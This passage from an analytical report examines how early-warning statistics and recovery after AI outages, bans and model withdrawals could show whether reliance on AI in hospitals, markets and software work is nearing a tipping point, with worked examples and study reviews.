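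An easier improvement is to set the trend, window and alarm threshold before looking at the data, then run the same test on quiet periods. Guttal and colleagues found their seven false alarms in share prices by looking beyond the known crashes. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recommends treating the signals as a reason to investigate further, not as firm predictions.

Better statistics and stricter rules cannot lengthen the record. A series that began with ChatGPT's release will cover only eight years by November 2030. In the example above, a continuous record would need 12.4 years, so the series will still be too short unless researchers can combine it with records from many other places.

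## Can many places stand in for many years?

A researcher who can't wait for a longer record could look at many hospitals, firms or countries at once. Ecologists do this with dry landscapes, where one satellite image can cover thousands of patches of vegetation. A single snapshot may show slowing down because connected places pass disturbances on to one another, and a disturbance that fades slowly has more time to spread.

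### What one snapshot can show

Take two hospitals whose doctors share the reading of scans with AI. Each hospital's AI share returns to its own normal level at the recovery rate λ. Doctors also move between the hospitals, and managers copy each other, so each hospital's deviation drifts towards the other's at a rate D. If x₁ and x₂ are the deviations,

dx₁ = [−λx₁ + D(x₂ − x₁)] dt + σ dW₁

and x₂ follows the same rule. If the shocks to the two hospitals are independent, solving the equations gives

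correlation between the hospitals = D/(λ + D)

The table uses D = 0.1, with variances in units of σ².

| Recovery rate λ | Correlation between the hospitals | Variance of one hospital over time | Variance between the hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.83 | 13.6 | 2.3 |

As recovery slows, the hospitals increasingly rise and fall together. Each hospital's variance over time grows 16-fold, but the variance between them only triples. The deviation that stops fading is shared by both hospitals, so it creates no difference between them. The gap between them closes at the rate λ + 2D, which stays above 0.2 even at the threshold. If the hospitals were barely connected, with D = 0.01, even their correlation would reach only 0.09 at λ = 0.1.

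With many hospitals, a researcher can compute similar statistics from one reading of each. Let xᵢ be the AI share in hospital i, x̄ the average and N the number of hospitals. Then

spatial variance = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (N − 1)

skewness = [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)³/N] / [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/N]^(3/2)

Moran's I = (N/W) × ΣΣAᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Moran's I measures how alike neighbours are. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if hospitals i and j are connected and 0 if not, and W is the sum of all the Aᵢⱼ. Suppose four hospitals connected in a row have AI shares of 50%, 55%, 65% and 70%. Their spatial variance is 83 and Moran's I is 0.4. If the shares are reordered to 50%, 70%, 55%, 65%, the variance is still 83 but Moran's I is −0.93. Calculating Moran's I therefore requires knowing which hospitals are connected.

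Guttal and Jayaprakash proposed spatial variance and skewness as warning signals in 2009, and ecologists soon added the correlation between neighbouring places. Skewness can change because deviations towards the other stable state take longer to fade than deviations away from it. *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions* (Kéfi, Guttal and colleagues, 2014) applied these signals to ten snapshots of each of three simulated landscapes as it turned into desert. In the first, variance and neighbour correlation rose and skewness fell, as expected. In the second, where the data showed only whether plants were present, variance rose but then fell just before the collapse. In the third, vegetation formed regular patterns, which required other measures, such as whether the vegetation had shrunk to isolated spots.

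### From landscapes to networks

Some firms and hospitals have far more connections than others, unlike points on a grid. In *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*, MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2025) simulated four systems on 35 networks, 30 of them from real data. The systems were a general model with two stable states, species that help one another, an epidemic and gene regulation. They moved the driver in small steps towards the first tipping point and took one snapshot at each step. They counted a signal as successful if it rose much faster near the tipping point than far from it, or if it turned from falling to rising.

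The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was the best signal overall, succeeding in 76% of cases. Skewness succeeded in 69%, variance in 54% and Moran's I in 48%. No signal was best in every system. On a regular grid, skewness worked in only two of the ten combinations of system, driver and direction, so experience with landscapes is a poor guide to networks.

Much of this success came from differences between the units' equilibria, not from slow recovery. When a driver pushed every unit upwards, the well-connected ones received more input from their neighbours, so they approached the threshold first and pulled away from the rest. When the researchers instead weakened the connections in the general model until the system collapsed, the units became more alike, and the coefficient of variation fell for most of the way to the collapse. If human translators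 depended on training that agencies run together, and that cooperation gradually broke down, the agencies might also look more alike as they approached a tipping point.

Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, separates the two effects:

expected spatial variance = variance of the equilibria + variance from fluctuations

As recovery slows, only the second part can grow without limit. The first part stays finite but can rise or fall, so it can look like the signal or mask it. The second part also stays finite if the deviation that recovers most slowly shifts every unit equally, as in the two hospitals.

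Masuda also finds that adding units does not make the estimate precise close to the threshold. The standard deviation of the spatial variance approaches 1.4 times its average, however many units there are, because one slow swing dominates all of them and a snapshot catches it at a single moment. Data from a thousand hospitals would show the swing's size at that moment clearly, but the researcher would still need snapshots from other times to learn how large such swings usually are.

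Differences between equilibria are easier to correct for. In *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) took each unit's average over a period far from the tipping point, subtracted it from that unit's readings, and then computed the variance across units. In simulations on 40 networks, this corrected variance rose on average towards the tipping point in all ten combinations they tested. It also did better than the variance of a single unit over time, even with 200 readings of that unit at each step.

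They then compared eight ways of choosing which units to observe. All eight, including random choice, worked about equally well, and observing about 20% of the units kept nearly all of the performance. Masuda, Aihara and MacLaren had taken a related approach in 2024, mixing time-series signals from different units, but their method requires many readings of each unit. For delegation, the later result, which so far rests only on simulations, suggests that a random sample of hospitals might do almost as well as a census.

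### Five countries that stay stable

Suppose that in five countries, the share of scans that AI reads follows the S-shaped curve from the earlier hospital example. The curves differ only in timing. Differences in law, wealth and language put each country one year behind the one before, so the shares reach 50% in years 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. No country influences another, and none has a tipping point. For Moran's I, countries next to each other in this order count as neighbours, as they might if countries with similar laws and languages also lie close together.

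| Year | Lowest and highest share | Spatial variance | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% and 5% | 4 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 2% and 50% | 393 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 12% and 88% | 992 | 0.55 |

Both statistics rise steeply even though every country recovers from disturbances as fast as before. A real loss of stability would be almost undetectable against this rise. If each country's share also fluctuates with a variance of 4, the total variance in year 8 is 397. A fivefold fall in the recovery rate would raise the variance of the fluctuations to 20 and the total variance to 413, an increase of only 4%.

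Subtracting each country's share in year 5 hardly helps, because it only reduces the figure of 393 to 321. The correction used by Bandara and colleagues removes initial differences, but these countries differ in how they respond as AI improves. Real data on generative AI would have the same weakness, because use was close to zero nearly everywhere when ChatGPT came out, leaving almost no early difference to subtract.

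### The same suppliers and the same release dates

Countries, firms and occupations also depend on the same few AI suppliers, so many of their shocks arrive together. A model release that raises AI use by the same amount everywhere doesn't change the spatial variance. But suppose a release adds 10 points in half of a large group of otherwise identical countries and 2 points in the other half, perhaps because the model handles some languages better. If fluctuations had produced a variance of 4, this difference would add 16 and bring the total to 20, the same rise as if recovery had become five times slower.

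Correlation is just as easy to misread. In the two-hospital example, it rises from 0.17 to 0.50 when λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1. It would rise by the same amount if λ stayed at 0.5 and the connection D grew from 0.1 to 0.5, for instance if the hospitals' AI systems began exchanging patients' records. Two hospitals with no connection would show the same rise if moving to a common supplier increased the shared part of their shocks from 17% to 50%. *SpatioTemporal Causal Network Diagnostics for Geographic Tipping Point Early Warning* (2026) also cautions that persistent noise common to neighbouring places can look like growing coherence.

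Firms in one trade and one country are the most promising units for a snapshot, since they share laws and a language and influence one another through customers and staff. A researcher would still need to map those links to use Moran's I. Occupations are harder to compare because their tasks differ, so 30% AI use may be far from a threshold for radiologists and past one for translators. Countries are the worst choice because there are fewer than 200 of them and their fixed differences are large.

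### Comparing places at different stages

A snapshot of connected units is easily confused with a comparison of separate places at different stages. The marsh and seagrass studies compared separate places, and used differences in their recovery to infer what rising stress would do to one place over time. *Leading indicators of grassland to woodland transitions along a spatial gradient* (Eby, Agrawal and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison across a savanna.

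The snapshot method needs units that influence one another and shocks that are mostly separate, whereas a comparison along a gradient works best when the places do not influence one another. The gradient comparison assumes that the places are alike except for the driver, so that a place under more stress shows the future of a place under less. It also requires a measure of recovery in each place, which a single reading of AI use does not provide.

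For AI, the driver varies too little from place to place. Flooding differs from one end of a marsh to the other, but the best AI models become available in most countries at about the same time and price. The price relative to local wages does differ, but countries with high wages also tend to have more doctors and different laws. If a hospital in a poor country took ten weeks to recover from a software failure and one in a rich country took two, the reason might be that the poorer hospital had nobody to cover extra shifts. We would learn little from this difference about what happens to the rich hospital as AI gets cheaper.

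A hospital group could create a gradient by randomly allowing each of its hospitals to use AI for a quarter, half or three quarters of their types of scan. If recovery were much slower at the higher levels, the cause would almost certainly be access to AI rather than an existing difference between the hospitals. Slower recovery still would not prove that a jump was coming, because recovery also slows in vegetation that thins out smoothly under grazing.

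### What panel data could still achieve

Panel data follow the same units over time, so a researcher can remove each hospital's own trend before combining the fluctuations. This solves the main problem in the five-country example. The yeast experiment came close to the ideal, with dozens of nearly identical populations under the same conditions.

Averaging across hospitals could make the estimate much more precise. For a single monthly record since ChatGPT's release, the standard error of a change in autocorrelation was 0.23. With 20 similar hospitals and independent shocks, it falls to 0.05, which would make a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 easy to detect. But more hospitals can't fully replace more months, because averaging doesn't remove the downward bias in autocorrelation estimates from short windows.

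Shared shocks shrink the gain. If r is the correlation between the shocks to any two hospitals,

number of independent hospitals they are worth = N / (1 + (N − 1)r²)

With r = 0.5, 20 hospitals give as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and adding more hospitals can never raise that number above four. The standard error therefore stays above 0.11, so a rise of 0.2 would never reach two standard errors.

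Subtracting each month's average across all the hospitals removes shocks that hit them equally. This works well if the hospitals do not influence one another. If they do, it also removes the shared deviation, where recovery slows most. In the two-hospital example, only the gap between the hospitals remains, and its recovery rate falls from 0.7 to 0.3 while λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1. It is therefore better to analyse the average and the remainder separately, although the average is still a single record and has the same limits as any other.

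Pooling also assumes that the hospitals slow down at the same time. If only 5 of the 20 were approaching a threshold, the average autocorrelation would rise by 0.05, no more than one standard error, instead of 0.2. Following each hospital separately would not solve this, because each record is too short.

The places that tip first may be a more practical warning for the rest. Ratajczak (2017) points out that when the most susceptible patches of an ecosystem change state, others may soon follow. In a panel of hospitals, a few might quickly come to rely almost entirely on AI and not return when its price rose or its quality fell. That would be more direct evidence of a threshold than a rise in variance, and it would come while most other hospitals still had doctors who could read scans.

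## What does recovery after AI and cloud outages reveal?

If a hospital's AI system fails for several days, the hospital can measure how quickly it recovers by timing its return to normal, because the disturbance has a known date. This direct test needs much less data than detecting a trend in variance or autocorrelation, which relies on chance fluctuations. However, it works only if the failure disturbs the quantity whose recovery the hospital wants to measure.

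### Timing a single recovery

If a deviation halves in time T, the recovery rate is

λ = ln 2 / T ≈ 0.69 / T

Suppose AI normally reads 60% of the hospital's scans, but a failure makes the doctors wary of it, and it reads only 40% when the service returns. If its share takes 1.4 weeks to climb to 50%, λ is about 0.5 per week. If the same climb takes seven weeks a few years later, λ has fallen to 0.1.

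A single large drop can give a useful estimate of λ despite chance fluctuations. With shocks of the same strength as in the earlier examples (σ = 2), one 20-point drop gives a λ of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.12. The hospital would need about 65 weeks of continuous records to get the same precision from ordinary fluctuations. A 4-point drop would be nearly useless, because the standard error would be about 0.6.

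The test applies van Nes and Scheffer's theory. Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, ran it on cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis but suffer in very strong light. A dense population shades itself, but it collapses once the light passes a critical level. Over a wide range of conditions, the population recovered more slowly from small disturbances as the light approached that level. Autocorrelation also rose. Chance still made the timing of the collapse impossible to predict, so Veraart and colleagues suggest using recovery speed to rank systems from resilient to fragile.

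*Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation* also found, in the field, that direct tests were more powerful than indirect statistics such as autocorrelation. In the Mauritanian experiment reported in *Evidence for ‘critical slowing down’ in seagrass*, large cleared patches low on the shore grew back faster than small ones higher up, so stress mattered more than the size of the disturbance. The season mattered too, since most regrowth came in the coolest months. A hospital would likewise have to avoid comparing an outage in August, when half its staff are away, with one in November.

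The course of a recovery can reveal more than its speed does. In *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, researchers disturbed yeast populations at daily dilution factors of 1,800, 1,700 and 1,600, with seven copies of each experiment. The populations changed most slowly at a density of about 39,000 cells per microlitre. The researchers predicted that with slightly less dilution, a population would jump to at least that density. If a hospital's AI use stalled at 30% for weeks on its way back to 60%, a second stable level might be close to appearing there.

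Repeated tests can change the system, though. *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* describes a later experiment in which cyanobacteria adapted to strong light, did not follow the course that theory predicted, and avoided extinction. People adapt too. A hospital that buys a second AI system after its first failure will recover faster next time, even if its doctors have become less able to work without AI.

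### Engineers, doctors and the return to AI

After a failure, the hospital can record how long engineers took to restore the service, how well doctors managed without it, and how quickly they handed the work back to AI. Repair time depends on things like spare servers, so the hospital can learn almost nothing from it about human influence.

How well doctors work during an outage shows how much of their ability they have kept. That ability gives a hospital influence over its AI supplier. If the hospital can manage for a month without the supplier, it can reject a price rise or an update it dislikes.

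The speed at which people return to AI after an outage measures how stable the current division of work is. If a hospital where AI already reads most scans returns to it quickly, delegation there is stable and therefore harder to reverse.

Where doctors still do most of the reading, we can learn about the state that people may want to protect by watching how AI use recovers after an outage. But an outage pushes AI use down, away from the feared threshold, while a free trial pushes it up, towards the threshold. Small pushes fade at the same rate in both directions, but large ones don't. In the fold equation with a λ of 1, a push halfway to the threshold fades at an initial speed of 0.25, and an equal push away from it fades at 0.75. Fast recovery from a large outage could therefore make the hospital look safer than it is.

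Short outages are also a poor test of how close skill is to collapse, because skill changes slowly. If practice restored skill as fast as disuse erodes it in Krakauer's fit, four hours without AI would restore about 0.2% of what the doctors had lost, and 19 days would restore about a quarter. AI use could therefore return to its previous level immediately after a four-hour outage, however close the doctors' skill was to collapse. The early laser experiment that disturbed the pump power failed for the same reason.

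A backlog that is cleared quickly can hide an outage. Suppose a hospital has 100 scans a day, of which AI reads 60 and doctors read 40. If the AI system fails on Monday and Tuesday and the doctors keep reading 40 a day, 120 scans pile up. If the AI system clears them on Wednesday, its share that day is 82%, but its share for the five-day week is still 60%, so a weekly record would not show the outage.

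### Trading shares while ChatGPT was down

ChatGPT outages make good natural experiments because their timing is unrelated to the stock market. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in US shares fell significantly during these outages. Chong's university article, *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports that eight outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, lowered trading volume by roughly 10%.

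The 10% drop in trading didn't come until about 30 minutes after an outage began, and it was larger for companies with fresh news, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place orders. We can't conclude that investors kept 90% of their ability, because many of them may never have used ChatGPT. If its users accounted for a fifth of trading, a 10% drop means they cut their trading by half. If they accounted for half, they cut it by a fifth.

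*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) studied 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024, comparing each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. Any investors who switched to another AI tool would have made these drops smaller.

In the same study, share prices moved together less while ChatGPT was down, a result more relevant to human influence. The strongest common pattern across the market explained 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns, compared with 17.0% normally. Small investors may have been forming more independent opinions, but professionals also affect share prices, and the study had no record of what anyone asked ChatGPT.

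Both studies compare trading during outages with trading at other times. This comparison measures how much trading fell but not how quickly it recovered, so we can't calculate a recovery rate from these studies.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 31 March 2023 and allowed it again on 28 April. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the regulator gave no warning and was not responding to ChatGPT's economic effects. Firms therefore had no time to prepare, and researchers could compare Italy with similar countries.

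*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) examined activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Italian users became less likely to release software in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, then soon returned to normal. This recovery in output would be evidence that the programmers had kept their ability to work without AI only if they managed by themselves. They may have done so, but they may also have used another coding assistant or reached ChatGPT through software that hides a user's location.

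Later studies disagree about whether output fell. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found that Italy's ChatGPT ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of users' work, though they closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced programmers produced more without ChatGPT, an effect that peaked two days into the ban. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal and estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4% and knowledge sharing by 9.6%. It notes that the 2024 study covered only a short period.

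The length of the period could matter, since programmers can spend a while finishing work they had already started. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so many of them probably hadn't yet lost much skill or reorganised their work around it. The ban is better evidence of ChatGPT's early value than of what a similar ban would do now.

Washington University in St. Louis (2023), summarizing a study by Bertomeu and colleagues, reports that the ban hurt Italian firms' productivity. But the study used firms' relative stock market value, which depends on what investors thought AI was worth and not directly on how employees coped.

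### What 297 developers did without Fable 5

The longest recent interruption removed two AI models but left others available. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models, until 1 July.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 on GitHub in those three days with 8,908 who used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The data came from pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) whose descriptions credited Claude. Fable 5's share of the 297 developers' pull requests dropped from 82.3% to 0.9%, and about three quarters named Opus 4.8 instead. In the two weeks after Fable 5 came back, its share was 26.9%.

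The gap between 82.3% and 26.9% does not show that recovery was slow. Hua selected these developers because they had used Fable 5 in its first three days, when they were probably trying it out, so 82.3% was not a settled level. About a third of the later requests credited Claude without naming a model, mostly because of one developer's custom label. Without those requests, Fable 5's share was about 41%. Anthropic had also released a new model, Sonnet 5, the day before Fable 5 returned.

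The developers' output hardly changed. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of requests accepted within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Across all their work, they opened 4.8 requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the withdrawal and 5.2 afterwards. This suggests they didn't depend on one particular model, but they could still have depended entirely on AI.

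The acceptance rate is also a crude measure. Projects had accepted almost 93% of these developers' requests before the release, so there was little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 requests, 95% of those that went through were accepted by the developer who submitted them or by a script using that developer's account, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A developer who had stopped checking the AI's code could have had the same acceptance rate as a careful one.

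### Failures that last hours

Large computing failures are even harder to interpret, because they disrupt much more than AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled flights for five days, while its main rivals recovered sooner. This difference mostly reflects engineering, since Delta had more trouble restarting the software that assigns its crews. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, interrupted ChatGPT along with other services, so researchers could not have attributed a drop in output that day to the loss of AI alone.

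Delegation may itself cause some failures. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* reports that several GitHub services were down for more than seven hours in August 2026 because traffic had outgrown their capacity. Programmers and their tools were saving 2.9 billion changes to code a month, up from 1.4 billion in April. If AI agents made many of those changes, growing AI use would bring more frequent shocks, and a comparison of recoveries over time would mix the effects of AI use with those of more frequent shocks.

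AI services fail often enough to provide many shocks, but the public logs are poor measures of their size. According to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), errors affected most Claude models for 1 hour and 18 minutes that day, although Anthropic announced a fix after 18 minutes. Its *Claude problems on 14 November 2026* (2026) lists an incident of 115 hours. That incident began with a fault that mainly stopped new users of the iPhone app from signing up with an Apple account, and the tracker then added other faults to the same entry. By logged duration, it was almost 90 times larger than the incident on 23 November, but it may have changed people's work less.

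Anthropic had also reported degraded service on 13 November, in *Elevated errors on claude.ai, the Claude API, and Claude Code* (2026). There were three incidents in 11 days, so an organisation that takes two weeks to recover would still be recovering from one when the next began.

Accounts from users can't fill the gap. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* analysed Reddit discussions of a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and found emotional attachment as well as practical reliance, but people who kept working without trouble had less reason to post.

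### How many outages would be enough?

If the hospital's AI use fell by 20 points every ten weeks, each recovery would have time to finish before the next drop. The hospital could then compare the average recovery rate in an early period with the average in a later one. The table gives the number of outages needed to detect a fall in the rate four times out of five, if the hospital requires a difference of two standard errors. The second column comes from the fold equation.

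| Fall in recovery rate | Driver's progress towards the fold | Outages needed in each period | Years for both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 36% | 23 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 64% | 5 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 to 0.25 | 75% | 3 | 1.2 |

Using ordinary fluctuations to detect the last of these falls would take more than seven years, even with continuous data. Data from a good series of outages would therefore be a great improvement.

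None of the natural experiments provides anything close to such a series. Each outage would have to leave AI use about equally far below normal, and the hospital would have to record the same outcome every time. The alternatives to the AI system would also have to stay the same, so a new supplier would break the series. If later outages lasted longer, recovery might take longer for that reason alone. The return times in the British car market have the same problem.

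Repeated shocks of equal size become more dangerous near the threshold if they push towards it, as free trials do. In the fold equation, a trial that at first covered 40% of the distance to the unstable equilibrium would cover 80% once the recovery rate had halved. The test would therefore be most dangerous when its result was most informative. Smaller trials would be safer, but the fluctuations would soon hide their effects.

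### Planned days without AI

A hospital could create comparable shocks by switching AI off on purpose. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar study of ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, who agreed to give up language models for four working days. The participants recorded each urge to use one in a diary, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

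Some participants postponed tasks until the study ended. Some accepted lower quality, such as emails in imperfect English, and some asked other people for help, which two of them found more useful than AI. A count of finished tasks would miss the lower quality, and the postponed work would later look like recovery when it was completed. Asking people for help is a sign that a human alternative still exists.

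The study didn't test participants' skills or measure how soon they went back to using AI, and its ten volunteers can't represent a workforce. One said they wouldn't have taken part if they'd had a coding assignment that week, so a voluntary drill will tend to miss the people who depend on AI most.

A hospital could measure how well its doctors can still read scans without AI, at little risk to patients. In one week of each month, doctors could be the first to read a random 30 of the 300 scans that AI normally reads. The AI system would then check them before any patient got a result. At ten minutes a scan, this would take doctors five hours a month. With 360 readings a year, a fall in accuracy from 90% one year to 85% the next would just reach two standard errors.

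Measuring how quickly doctors return to using AI would be much more disruptive. The hospital would have to switch the system off for long enough to change doctors' habits, then let them decide how much to use it. Two weeks without AI would leave doctors with 600 extra scans to read, which would take 100 hours. Patients would wait longer, and some might get a worse diagnosis if the AI system had been catching things that doctors miss.

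Drills also tend to make an organisation look more capable than it would be in a real failure. Managers can book extra doctors for the date or send urgent cases to a neighbouring hospital. If a shared supplier failed, the neighbouring hospital would need its doctors too. Surprise drills would stop managers from booking extra doctors in advance, but managers could still send cases to neighbouring hospitals unless several hospitals took part at once.

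The practice may be more useful than the measurement. In simulations by Park and colleagues, periodic AI failures preserved skill, and so did requiring people to do 20% of tasks unaided. The kind of practice also matters. Park and colleagues cite a study by Casner and Schooler in which airline pilots who had relied on autopilots for years could still fly well by hand, but 38% failed basic tests of whether they understood the aircraft's situation. A hospital drill that only counted the scans doctors read could miss the same weakness, so it should also include cases where doctors have to notice that something is wrong and decide what to do.
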